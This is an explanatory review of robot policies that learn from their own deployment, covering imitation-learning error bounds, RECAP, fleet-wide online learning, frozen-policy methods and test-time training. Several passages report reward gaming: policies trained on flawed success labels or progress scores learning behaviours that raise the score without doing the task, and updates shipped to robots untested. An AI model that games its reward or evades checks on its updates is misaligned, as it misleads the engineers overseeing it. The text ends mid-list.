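# Robots that learn from their own deployment: generalisation, drift, feedback loops and unverified updates

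## What does it mean for a robot to learn from its own deployment?

Deployment learning means using recordings of a robot's own work to change the software that controls it. Factory robots have traditionally repeated motions that an engineer programmed, and a robot with learned software usually runs the same version until its maker ships another. In 2025 and 2026 several companies began to use deployment learning with large general-purpose models. Their robots fold laundry, restock shelves or pack orders while a computer records each attempt. The companies use the recordings to train a new version of the control software, which the same robots then run.

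Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that trains such models, published accounts by two customers. One, Ultra, uses robots to pack online orders in American warehouses. When the model has trouble, a remote worker takes control and completes the order correctly, and the recording helps train the next model. A correction in one warehouse can therefore change how every robot in the fleet packs a few months later.

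### One attempt at a task

A job from a research fleet shows what such a recording contains. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), robots packed a pair of shoes into a shoebox and put the box neatly in place. Each robot has two arms with grippers and three cameras, one at the head and one at each wrist. A neural network takes in the camera images and a short written instruction and outputs the next 30 positions for the arms, which move through them at 30 per second. The network then gets fresh images and outputs 30 more, so it makes roughly one decision a second. The longer jobs take three to five minutes, or about 180 to 300 decisions per attempt. At the end, the attempt is labelled 1 for success or 0 for anything else.

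A robot's *policy* is a neural network that has learned to turn what the robot senses, and the instruction it was given, into actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, write it as π(a|o), the probability that the policy gives to action a for observation o. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. A *deployment episode* is the record of one attempt by a robot in use, with its observations, actions and outcome. An *intervention* is a part of an episode in which a person takes over to correct the robot.

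A policy's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network. A current VLA has billions of them. A *checkpoint* is one saved version of the weights. A *frozen policy* keeps the weights it had on release. It is the usual baseline for deployment learning, because a robot that learns on the job should at least outperform one that does not.

Most policies get their first weights from *imitation learning*. A person usually steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements, as *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes for lay readers. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's predicted actions match the person's. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over an episode. It needs no demonstration of the right action, but a person or another model has to distinguish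 good outcomes from bad ones. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing checkpoint on a narrower set of data. For instance, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a general VLA on 337 hours of demonstrations of their own eight tasks before any learning on the job began.

Deployment learning, then, is fine-tuning on the robot's own episodes. It can imitate the interventions, reinforce whatever led to success, or do both.

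### Why demonstrations are not enough

According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Amin and colleagues, it is not hard to get a robot to succeed in half its attempts with a frozen policy trained only on human demonstrations, but it is very hard to get it to succeed in all of them. Failures start with a minor error, such as the gripper closing a little to one side of the shoe, which then tips over and lies against the wall of the box. Skilled operators seldom leave a shoe like that, so the demonstrations contain few or no examples of it. The robot is now *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning in a situation unlike the data its policy was trained on, and its next action is more likely to be wrong than the last one was. Each wrong action moves the scene further from that data.

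A robot's actions determine its later inputs, whereas a program that sorts photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next. This influence breaks the usual machine learning assumption that training and test data come from the same source. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much breaking that assumption can harm performance.

Let T be the number of decisions in an episode. Let ε be the chance that the policy departs from what the expert would do, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Every step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total over the episode. Writing π for the learned policy and π* for the expert, the result is

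J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

Over T steps, the policy makes εT mistakes on average while it is still in states like those in its training data. At worst, a mistake can leave the robot unable to recover for the rest of the episode, leading to errors on up to T steps. Multiplying the two gives εT².

A policy that errs once in a thousand decisions (ε = 0.001) on a five-minute job with T = 300 would make an average of 0.3 errors per episode in states like those in its training data, and about three episodes in four would contain none. Yet the bound on extra cost is 0.001 × 300² = 90, nearly a third of the episode. An error rate that would be very good for sorting photographs therefore guarantees little here.

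Could it really get that bad? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the extra cost does grow with the square of T in some problems. They cite one in which a program predicts a sequence and each of its outputs becomes its next input. The expected number of mistakes there can reach

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2,

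which is what one gets if every error persists until another error happens to cancel it. With the same ε and T this comes to about 37, well short of 90 and still more than a hundred times the 0.3 slips that started it.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to train the policy on situations it gets into itself. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then runs, mistakes included, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. A new policy trains on these answers and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the data include tipped-over shoes and how the expert would right them.

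The bound then becomes J(π*) + uεT, plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and does not depend on the length of the job, so the extra cost grows in proportion to T. For ε = 0.001 and T = 300, the extra term is 0.3 when u = 1 and 1.5 when u = 5. But if a wrong action can't be undone, such as dropping a glass that breaks, u may be as large as T, which brings the extra term back to 90.

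In the DAgger bound, ε is the error rate over the situations that the learner reaches. These are messier than the expert's, so the rate may well exceed one in a thousand. The number of rounds has to grow roughly with uT. The guarantee applies to at least one of the policies produced during those rounds, but not necessarily the last, and the original algorithm finishes by picking the one that performs best on a validation test. All of these figures, including the 90 and 0.3 seconds per box for the shoe-packing robot, are upper bounds under stated assumptions, not predictions of how much time a robot will lose.

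Experiments support the general lesson. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of improving a policy. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of the robots' own work, with people stepping in to correct them, raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The comparison favours the second method a little, because three hours is time on the clock, probably with several robots running at once, and the robots had usually practised with around 70% of the objects in the test. Even so, a gap of that size is hard to explain unless the corrections addressed mistakes the demonstrations never covered.

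Corrections don't always help, though. Wang and colleagues tested a variant, HG-DAgger, in which a supervisor takes over only when the robot seems about to fail. The score for packing shoes rose from 0.70 to 0.90, but the score for making fruit juice stayed at 0.66, and the score for brewing tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60, a drop small enough to be noise. Wang and colleagues suspect that human corrections vary too much from one to the next. The theorem assumes an expert who answers for every situation, but real supervisors don't.

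### How soon an episode changes the policy

The delay between an episode and the update that uses it is the time people have to notice that something is wrong. Robots that learn from their own deployment currently update at three different speeds.

In *test-time training*, the weights change during the task. Usually no human label is available, because nobody can yet judge an unfinished attempt. Updating mid-task might let a robot adapt to a slippery box before dropping it. It also means that the policy at the end of an episode differs from the one at the start.

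A fleet of robots can share an update within minutes, but a worthwhile improvement can take hours. In the system of Pan and colleagues, ten robots send their episodes to a central computer, which mixes them with stored demonstrations and publishes new weights every 25 training steps. The robots load new weights only between episodes, because a change halfway through would corrupt the record of what a given policy did. Wang and colleagues, with 16 robots, measured a median of 41 seconds for a finished episode to become available for training and 38 seconds for a new policy to reach a robot. In the shelf-restocking trials of Pan and colleagues, one robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success, and four robots needed 72. In both groups' published algorithms, the central computer sends new weights to the robots without testing them first.

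The slowest way is to gather episodes in batches and train between releases. RECAP, a method from Amin and colleagues, alternates between collecting episodes on a task and retraining on them. Ultra's packing robots also learn in batches, as do the laundry robots of Weave, the other customer in Physical Intelligence's account. Weave reports that adding its own data to the model's base training cut missed grasps by 42% and interventions by half. According to its release list, Physical Intelligence has released its main models five to seven months apart, which leaves plenty of time for testing. That pace may not last, since in October 2026 the company opened a trial service that lets customers upload data and fine-tune models for their own robots.

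### Learning with fixed weights

A system can also improve with use without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes such a system for software agents that answer simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and it can search its collection of rules in later conversations. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without a memory when it was told only whether each attempt was right or wrong, and to 2.6 times when it was given the correct solution after each failure. Some of this gain is recall, because the agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times.

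Robots have begun to work in a similar way. GPT-Policy, as summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Apprentissage robotique en contexte avec des agents VLM* (2026), stores visual changes that matter for the task. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra uses them to propose actions, and a separate controller checks each action, carries it out and reports the result. Videos of people doing the task raised a real robot's success rate without task-specific retraining. Examples of the robot's own actions helped further on tasks that depend on delicate contact, which fits the suspicion that some skills are hard to teach by showing or telling alone.

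Deployment learning changes a model's weights, whereas an agent with fixed weights can learn by collecting written rules. Tablan and colleagues list the drawbacks of changing weights: it requires training equipment, risks the loss of old skills, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety checks every time. Written rules are also easier to inspect and correct. An engineer can read a rule, delete it, or give it to another model, but a weight change spreads the effect of an episode over millions of numbers and can't be edited in the same way. An agent with fixed weights still behaves differently as its collection of rules grows, and a bad rule can also do harm.

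A more conservative approach is to leave the policy unchanged and build safeguards around it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect when a robot is about to fail. Such a monitor can stop a bad attempt, but it does not make the policy better at the next one.

### Two claims about deployment data

The argument for changing the weights is that deployment data cover what designers could not foresee. Wang and colleagues argue that robots in homes and shops keep encountering objects, layouts, requests and rare failures that no training set contained. Any single robot encounters only a few of these, but a fleet encounters many, and a shared policy can learn from them all. The improvements at Weave and in the shelf-restocking trials are consistent with this, but they mostly show robots getting better at jobs they already had. They don't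 establish whether the learning carries over to situations that are new to the whole fleet.

The opposing claim is that a policy trained on data it helped to produce can go wrong without anyone noticing. The policy's own actions determine which situations are recorded. Physical Intelligence concedes that a policy trained only to copy what it did before would learn to repeat its mistakes, so someone or something has to sort good behaviour from bad. Suppose the sorting overlooks damage, and a robot that crushes the toe of a shoe but gets the lid shut receives a 1. The next policy will crush more shoes, the recorded success rate will go up, and the engineers watching that rate will have reason to think the policy has improved.

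## How are deployment episodes turned into a new policy?

A success label, 1 or 0, covers a whole attempt. In Amin and colleagues' T-shirt folding task, the robot has 200 seconds and receives 50 commands a second, so one label may cover 10,000 commands. Successful attempts still include some bad commands, and most of the commands in a failed attempt are probably fine. Wang and colleagues point out that a failure near the end of tea-making can come from a poor grasp much earlier. Retraining therefore needs a way to identify which parts of an episode are worth copying.

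The crudest way is to discard the failed episodes and imitate the rest. This helps a little. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues found that it raised a two-armed robot's success rate from 40% to 55% at stacking cups and from 25% to 30% at slotting a credit card into a wallet, after which performance stopped improving. If a robot fails most of its attempts, the method discards most of the data, and what remains mainly shows situations the robot could already handle. The new policy also copies any fumbles in the successful episodes.

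### RECAP: a mark on every action

RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 model, keeps the failures. After a batch of episodes, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the label fixes a reward r for every time step t. If T is the last step, Amin and colleagues set

- r_t = 0 if t = T and the attempt succeeded,
- r_t = −C if t = T and the attempt failed,
- r_t = −1 at every earlier step,

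where C is a large constant. From any moment in a successful attempt, the rewards still to come add up to minus the number of steps remaining. A slow success therefore scores lower than a quick one, and a failure scores lower than either.

A second, smaller neural network then learns to predict that total from the camera images and the instruction. This network is a *value function*, a learned estimate of how well an episode will end from a given moment. It trains on recorded episodes, where the computer can simply count the true total. A prediction of −2,000 halfway through a shirt means about 2,000 steps, or 40 seconds, to go. (The published system rescales the totals to lie between −1 and 0, because jobs differ in length.)

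The *advantage* of an action measures whether the next stretch of the episode went better or worse than the value function predicted. After each round of deployment, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+49}) + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t),

where V(o_t) is the prediction from what the robot observes at step t. Suppose the prediction starts at −2,000. Fifty steps cost 50 points, so after ordinary progress it should stand at −1,950, and A = −50 − 1,950 + 2,000 = 0. If it stands at −1,900, the robot has done 100 steps' worth of folding in 50, and A = +50. If a sleeve slips and it stands at −2,100, A = −150. In one recorded laundry episode the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a shirt it had already folded. The robot recovers and the attempt counts as a success, but the advantage around the swing is negative.

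The computer marks each action positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold. The threshold isn't zero, so "positive" does not quite mean "better than expected". Amin and colleagues generally chose it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts was positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they reduced that share to about 10%.

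Finally, the policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. During deployment, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

The reasoning behind this is a use of Bayes' rule. Write π_ref for the behaviour recorded in the data and I for a positive mark. Then

π_ref(a | I, o) = π_ref(a | o) × p(I | a, o) / p(I | o).

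Conditioning the policy on a positive mark makes each action more or less likely according to how often it was marked positive. RECAP builds on an earlier result that a policy conditioned this way is at least as good as π_ref, provided the marks follow the true advantages and the network fits the data exactly. But π_ref is a mixture of human operators and every earlier version of the policy, and the latest version may already be better than that mixture. A round of training could therefore make the robot worse even when the guarantee holds.

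Amin and colleagues label every action a person takes while correcting the robot as positive, whatever advantage the value function would give it. Only the robot's own actions in the same episode go through the usual comparison. They chose this rule because, following DAgger, they assume the expert is right. But they concede that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over mid-task is disruptive. Under this rule, even a hesitant correction is labelled as something to copy. They consider corrections good for fixing large mistakes, and the robot's own attempts better for refining details such as speed.

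### What RECAP achieved

For T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts on four robots and no corrections, because the policy had become nearly as fast as a skilled operator and left little for a person to correct. For folding and labelling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Espresso-making had a single round, with 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections. Each round of retraining took about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. It restarted from the pretrained checkpoint, which helped to avoid drift.

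The main measure is throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. Compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task, RECAP more than doubled throughput for espresso and for a varied pile of laundry, and cut failures by about half. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Amin and colleagues ran these tests in the setting where they had collected the data, so the figures measure improvement on tasks the robot had practised.

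Throughput on box assembly fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, even though the success rate rose in both. Throughput is the success rate times the number of attempts per hour, so the robot must have become slower before it became faster. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the task being long and needing more data. Checking only the success rate would have missed the slowdown, but anyone who judged the first update by throughput alone would have rejected it.

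In a narrower experiment, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led the earlier policy to fold it collar down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections in training, raised the success rate to 97%. This suggests that 1,200 labelled attempts can correct a specific fault, at least when the scene hardly varies. On the T-shirts-and-shorts data, replacing the marking method with a standard alternative, which gives more weight to high-advantage actions and largely ignores the rest, produced a much slower policy.

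### Learning While Deploying: one policy for a fleet

RECAP trains a separate specialist for each task, in batches, whereas a system built by Wang and colleagues at the robot maker AgiBot trains one policy for eight tasks while the robots are working. Four robots did the four restocking tasks, which covered shelves, a freezer and a cooler. Each of the other four tasks had three robots: brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. All 16 robots ran for four hours, giving about 60 robot-hours of data, and the central computer sent them a new policy every 50 training steps.

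The robots started with a policy trained offline on 652 hours of recordings, about half of which were demonstrations. Another 188 hours were "play", in which a person steered the robot into awkward situations to explore how things go wrong. Roughly a third of the whole collection consisted of failures.

The reward is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9999. At 30 steps a second, a success three minutes away is worth 0.58 and one five minutes away is worth 0.41. This discounting favours faster successes without a separate time penalty.

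A *critic*, written Q(s, a), scores a one-second movement a in a situation s. It works together with a *distributional value model*, which describes the spread of scores that recorded movements received in that situation. For example, most recorded attempts that started with a shoe lying on its side in the box went badly, but a few ended with a neat recovery. An average would give this situation a low score and hide the recoveries, whereas a distribution shows them as a small cluster of high scores.

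To train the critic, the computer moves each movement's score towards the reward it earned plus an estimate for the situation it led to:

y = r + γ^H × Quantile_τ(V(s′)).

Here s′ is the next situation, H is the length of the movement (30 steps) and γ is 0.9999. The quantile is the score a fraction τ of the way up the recorded movements when they are ranked from worst to best, so τ = 0.9 gives an optimistic estimate. Unlike RECAP's value function, which learns from how each episode actually ended, this critic learns from its own later estimates, so it can credit a good start in a failed attempt with a good finish from another. But one inflated estimate can also inflate the estimates for earlier movements. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by using only scores of movements in the data, and by lowering τ where the spread of scores is wide.

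The distribution seems worth using on long tasks. After online learning, the average score on the four long tasks was 0.91 with the distribution and 0.78 when a single number replaced it and nothing else changed. On restocking, the two versions scored nearly the same.

The policy update then aims for

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

The *reference policy* π_β is the one trained by imitation before any reinforcement learning. The target multiplies the reference's probability for each movement by a bonus that grows with the critic's score, and λ controls the strength of that bonus. A movement that the reference would almost never make stays rare unless its score is very high, which limits the damage from a moderately wrong critic. Because the reference never changes, this limit does not shift as the policy is updated.

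The policy produces a movement by refining random noise over several steps, and training it toward that target through all the steps at once is unstable. The method instead converts the critic's assessment of the finished movement into a separate target for each step. Online learning changes only the part of the network that generates movements and leaves the part that interprets images and language frozen. About half of each training batch comes from the older recordings.

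Unlike RECAP, this system treats interventions like any other movement in the data. Their reward depends on how the episode ended, so a clumsy correction can receive a low score.

The table gives the results. The restocking column averages four tasks.

| Method | Restocking | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
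| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before online learning | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after online learning | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The paper describes 0.95 as an average success rate, but only the restocking scores are success rates. On the long tasks, evaluators scored each of five to eight sub-steps 1 for success, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure, then averaged the scores. If each of six sub-steps independently went perfectly 91% of the time, only 57% of attempts would be faultless.

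The comparison with RECAP is also less direct than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues gave RECAP two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, twice what their own method had online, but did not train it on the play data or the recordings of earlier policies. RECAP also started from an ordinary imitation policy and learned from unaided attempts, though Amin and colleagues generally got their best results from a mix of unaided attempts and corrections. The rise from 0.88 to 0.95 is better evidence for learning from deployment, because the same method ran before and after. But the online stage also used a more optimistic τ, so the new data may not account for the whole rise.

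Wang and colleagues explain in detail in their appendices how the system avoids losing data. The computer retries failed uploads and downloads, and all training machines work from the same version of the collection. They describe no test of a new checkpoint before the robots load it, whether on a spare robot, in simulation or against recorded episodes. The fixed reference, the older data in each batch and the operators standing by protect against a bad update. They list the lack of an explicit model of safe execution among the system's limitations. In RECAP, the few hundred attempts collected with a new policy also show how well it performs.

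### Keeping the large policy frozen

Two other designs leave the VLA alone during trial and error, which happens in a smaller network instead.

*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLD, short for Probe, Learn, Distill. The method freezes the vision-language-action (VLA) model and trains a small corrective policy for each task. At every step the robot executes a_b + a_δ, where a_b is the VLA's action and a_δ is the small policy's correction, kept within a set limit. Reinforcement learning adjusts the small policy until the combination almost always succeeds. In simulation, performance dropped at first while the corrections were still exploratory, which would matter on a robot filling real orders.

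The next stage produces training data. The VLA runs alone for a random number of steps and makes its usual mistakes, then the corrective policy joins in and completes the task. The VLA then learns from the successful recordings by ordinary imitation. Its weights change only at this point, after the trial and error is over.

The random head start was important. Xiao and colleagues trained three policies to pick up a cube with a robot arm, each on 200 successful recordings from a different source. The policy trained on PLD's recordings succeeded in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 16 for the one trained on recordings from a different reinforcement-learning method and 10 for the one trained on human demonstrations. The weaker policies often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. This had never happened to the human demonstrators or the other method, whereas PLD's recordings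 included getting out of that corner. All three policies scored 30 out of 30 at inserting a peg, so the benefit depends on whether the robot can get stuck in this way during the task.

Q-Planning, which Giridhar and colleagues propose as an alternative to copying successes, leaves the policy unchanged. The frozen policy generates a few dozen possible movements, a critic with about a billion parameters scores them, and the robot executes a weighted average in which movement n has weight proportional to exp(Q_n/λ). After each round of attempts, only the critic learns. It can learn from failed attempts, which receive no reward, whereas an imitation policy cannot use examples of what not to do.

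Over five rounds of 20 attempts, the success rate rose from 40% to 90% on the cup task and from 25% to 80% on the wallet task. A critic trained only on the original demonstrations had already raised the rates to 65% and 40%, so the deployment episodes account for the remaining 25 and 40 points. Each rate is based on 20 attempts, so the 90% (18 successes) could easily be off by ten points or more, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

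In a simulated benchmark, averaging the candidate movements, weighted by score, reached 99%, while always choosing the top-scoring movement levelled off at 95%. With the published settings, where scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 1, the best candidate can weigh at most about 2.7 times as much as the worst, so the result stays fairly close to a plain average. Averaging can fail when candidates disagree, since the average of a movement that passes a cup on the left and one that passes it on the right would hit the cup. Perhaps the candidates seldom disagreed about which side to pass, and averaging smooths out errors in the critic's scores.

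The frozen policy also limits what Q-Planning can learn. If the policy never suggests a movement that works, the critic has nothing useful to select. However, keeping the policy frozen lets engineers restore the original behaviour by switching the critic off.

### Corrections without a person

A failed episode records what the robot did but doesn't show what would have worked. RECAP gets that information partly from operators. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), which generates this information with learned models. DGAC retrains the policy without anyone having to demonstrate a correction.

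The method needs a *dynamics model*, which predicts how the scene will look after a given movement, and a value function, which estimates progress. Both learn first from about a million video samples of people handling objects, then from robot episodes. For each moment in a failed attempt, the computer looks for a moment in a successful attempt with similar progress and appearance. If it finds none close enough, it skips the moment. Otherwise, it generates several movements by blending what the policy would do in the failed scene with what it would do in the successful one. The dynamics model predicts the result of each movement, and the one with the best predicted result replaces the original in the training data.

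Success rose from 40% to 81% across seven tasks on two kinds of robot after two rounds of 20 attempts per task. Chen and colleagues compared DGAC with RECAP without human corrections on five tasks, where DGAC reached 85% and RECAP 61%. RECAP had far less data in this comparison than its inventors used, which was hundreds of attempts per round.

Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections by returning the robot to 30 failed situations and having it execute a proposed correction before the normal policy took over again. The top-ranked correction led to success 19 times, the middle-ranked one 10 times and the lowest-ranked one once. The ranking clearly helps identify good corrections, but more than a third of the top-ranked ones still failed. The quality of the corrections used for training matters a good deal, since a policy trained on randomly chosen corrections did worse (52%) than one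 trained with none (63%).

Some failures cannot be corrected. Two annotators examined 37 failed attempts and found that in 8 of them the scene had changed in a way that made the task impossible to finish. The method should have skipped every moment when the task was impossible, but 18% of these moments passed every check and went into the training data with a supposed correction attached. They made up about 7% of all corrections. The policy still improved overall, so it could tolerate this share, but a job with more breakages would produce more of these invalid corrections.

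### What people still have to do

All of these robots began with human demonstrations of their tasks, from 25 per task for DGAC to 337 hours for the AgiBot fleet. PLD needs no additional human teleoperation to generate its post-training data, as Lin (2026) notes in *Online Policy Improvement via Reliable Critics and Deployment-Aligned Data*, but PLD's real-robot experiments with the cube and peg started from 200 teleoperated recordings.

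Corrections are the most demanding kind of help, because a skilled person has to watch the robot and react in time. More than half of RECAP's espresso episodes and over a third of its box episodes included corrections. In the AgiBot fleet, an operator steps in whenever an attempt seems to need it. PLD, Q-Planning and DGAC use no corrections once learning has begun.

Resetting the scene between attempts is duller work but harder to avoid. Someone has to unfold the shirt or put the socks back, and both RECAP and DGAC depend on people for this. Xiao and colleagues avoided it in one experiment by making the job a loop. Two arms picked up a graphics card, plugged it into a computer board, moved it to another slot, then unplugged it and put it back on the table. The loop ran for an hour without help. This doesn't work for tasks that can't be undone, such as brewing tea or slicing fruit. In ordinary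 use, the next customer or order may supply a fresh scene, which is one practical advantage of learning from deployment rather than in a laboratory.

Each of these methods needs a *success judge*, the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The graphics-card loop used a trained classifier, while RECAP, DGAC and Q-Planning's real-robot trials used people. For box assembly, RECAP had raters check, among other things, whether the box was damaged and whether it was stacked stably, then combined these checks into one label. A fault that no rater was asked to look for doesn't affect the reward unless it also slows the robot down.

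## Can a robot usefully update itself in the middle of a task?

RECAP and the AgiBot fleet learn from completed, labelled attempts. Test-time training happens before an attempt has a label, so it needs a *substitute signal*, something the computer can measure during the attempt that usually accompanies success.

A mid-task update also takes effect before anyone can tell whether it was right. It changes the robot's next actions, so it can alter the observations later used to judge it, as Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *VANE*. If a shoe tips over ten seconds after an update, the robot can't return to the moment of the update and try again with the old weights.

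Most of these methods limit the damage by changing only a small part of the policy. Some train a *LoRA* adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Others change a *latent prompt*, a block of learned numbers that the policy takes as input alongside the written instruction.

### Estimated progress as a reward

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, present TT-VLA, which uses a second model to estimate how much of the task is done. The estimate p_t runs from 0 to 1, and the reward for each action is the change in it:

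r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}.

If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.43, the action gets a reward of 0.03. If the banana then drifts away from the plate and the estimate falls to 0.38, that action gets −0.05. Every eight steps, or about 20 times in a 160-step episode, the computer adjusts a LoRA adapter to make the rewarded actions more likely and the penalised ones less likely. The training objective gives no credit for shifting an action's probability by more than 20% in one update, but TT-VLA has no rule for skipping an update. The computer reloads the original policy before each episode, so neither good nor bad updates carry over to the next attempt.

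Unlike RECAP, TT-VLA has no value function. A single episode holds too little data to train one, and the obvious ready-made choice, the progress still to be made (1 − p), cancels the signal. The advantage of an action would be

(p_t − p_{t−1}) + (1 − p_t) − (1 − p_{t−1}) = 0,

because every bit of progress gained is a bit less left to gain. Liu and colleagues therefore count only the immediate reward. This is short-sighted, since putting a shoe down to get a better grip would probably look like a step backwards. On the short pick-and-place tasks they tested, counting later rewards as well gave slightly worse results.

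TT-VLA was tested on four VLAs in simulation, under 15 kinds of change such as unfamiliar objects, new table surfaces and an object that jumps to another spot early in the episode. When averaged within each of three groups of changes, success rates were 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points higher than those of the frozen policies. The largest single gain, from 20.4% to 29.6%, came with two unfamiliar containers on the table. Each success rate comes from 240 trials, so a rise of two points on one task could easily be chance. But the rate rose in 56 of the 60 combinations of model and task and fell in none, which is hard to explain by chance.

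The frequency of updates mattered. In five of six comparisons, a policy updated after every step instead of every eighth performed no better than the frozen policy.

Liu and colleagues also tried two signals borrowed from language models. *Perplexity minimisation* adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to its input, here the written instruction. *Majority voting* samples eight actions, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the samples that match it. Across three tasks and two models, perplexity minimisation scored below the frozen policy in four of six cases and majority voting in at least five; the sixth depends on which of two conflicting figures in the paper is right. The losses were at most about three points. Neither signal is closely tied to success at the task. A policy can assign a high probability to the instruction "put banana on plate" and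 still miss the plate, and if six of the eight sampled actions share an error, majority voting reinforces it.

Progress is closer to what the robot is meant to achieve, but models can estimate it wrongly. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed partly for estimating progress, gave the maximum score to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it was supposed to lie on. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), policies trained on scores from general-purpose models such as GPT-5 learned behaviours that raised the score without solving the task. TT-VLA uses a more specialised estimator, and because it reloads the policy each time, such behaviours have little chance to build up. They would be a greater risk in a version that kept its updates.

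### Comparing a prediction with what happened

Some policies predict an image of the scene a few steps ahead and then choose actions to suit it. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes T3VF, a method for training such policies on their prediction errors. Four steps after a prediction, the camera records the actual scene, and T3VF compares the two images. This requires neither a reward model nor a person. After every four pairs of images, T3VF updates only the *query tokens*, a small set of learned inputs that help to form the predicted image.

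A large difference between the predicted and observed images can mean that the model predicted the wrong image, or that it predicted the right one but the robot then moved badly. Training the image prediction helps only in the first case. T3VF therefore samples five possible actions at each step, measures how much they disagree, and trains on the step only if the disagreement is among the lowest 30% of the last ten steps. This assumes that the robot is less likely to have moved badly when the sampled actions agree.

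T3VF was tested on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the camera angle, the lighting and five other conditions. It raised the success rate from 49.3% to 52.1% when the model had already trained on such variations. Without that training, the rate rose only from 39.8% to 40.3%, and results got worse under three of the seven kinds of variation. The smaller gain is disappointing because T3VF is intended for unfamiliar conditions.

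The gain also depended on the details of the filter. When the robot's starting position was altered, the frozen model succeeded in 29.0% of attempts. Updating without a filter gave 29.8%, filtering with a fixed limit on disagreement gave 28.6%, and filtering with a limit relative to recent steps gave 31.8%. The full method made each attempt take about 1.3 times as long.

Even with a perfect filter, a robot that learns from prediction error could predict well and still act badly. If its model correctly predicts that the robot is about to knock over a cup, there is no prediction error to learn from.

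### Unstable updates

*TTT-VLA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate system from TT-VLA, uses a signal that is even easier to obtain. An extra part of the network predicts the position of the robot's hand and gripper, and the robot's sensors provide the correct position for comparison. The update changes only the latent prompt.

Updating the prompt after every new sample sharply reduced the success rate, and the prompt tended to collapse, meaning it stopped carrying useful information. The researchers suspect that one sample is too little to base an update on. Their main version therefore first runs the frozen policy for about 800 attempts on the simulated WidowX robot arm and stores both successes and failures. It then makes 500 updates from batches of 128 samples, which takes about 15 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. This avoids the collapse, but the robot no longer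 learns in the middle of a task.

The success rate on the WidowX tasks rose from 63.5% to 67.4%. Of 800 episodes, 145 went from failure to success and 114 went from success to failure. If the updates had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. When the update helped, it often changed a single decision. In one episode, the frozen policy grasped a carrot but kept pushing down towards the table, while the adapted policy lifted it.

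VANE keeps the updates within the task but tests each one first. It has a bank of eight latent prompts, and a frozen part of the network chooses two of them to suit the current scene and instruction. The learning signal is again a prediction about the future, this time of a compressed description of the image eight steps ahead. An update then goes through these stages:

1. The computer watches for a sudden shift in which parts of the image the network relies on. In an example that Ji and colleagues show, such shifts coincide with touching, gripping and lifting an object.
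2. It makes one training step on a copy of the prompts, while the old prompts continue to control the robot.
3. On the next four usable predictions, it compares the errors of the old and new prompts.
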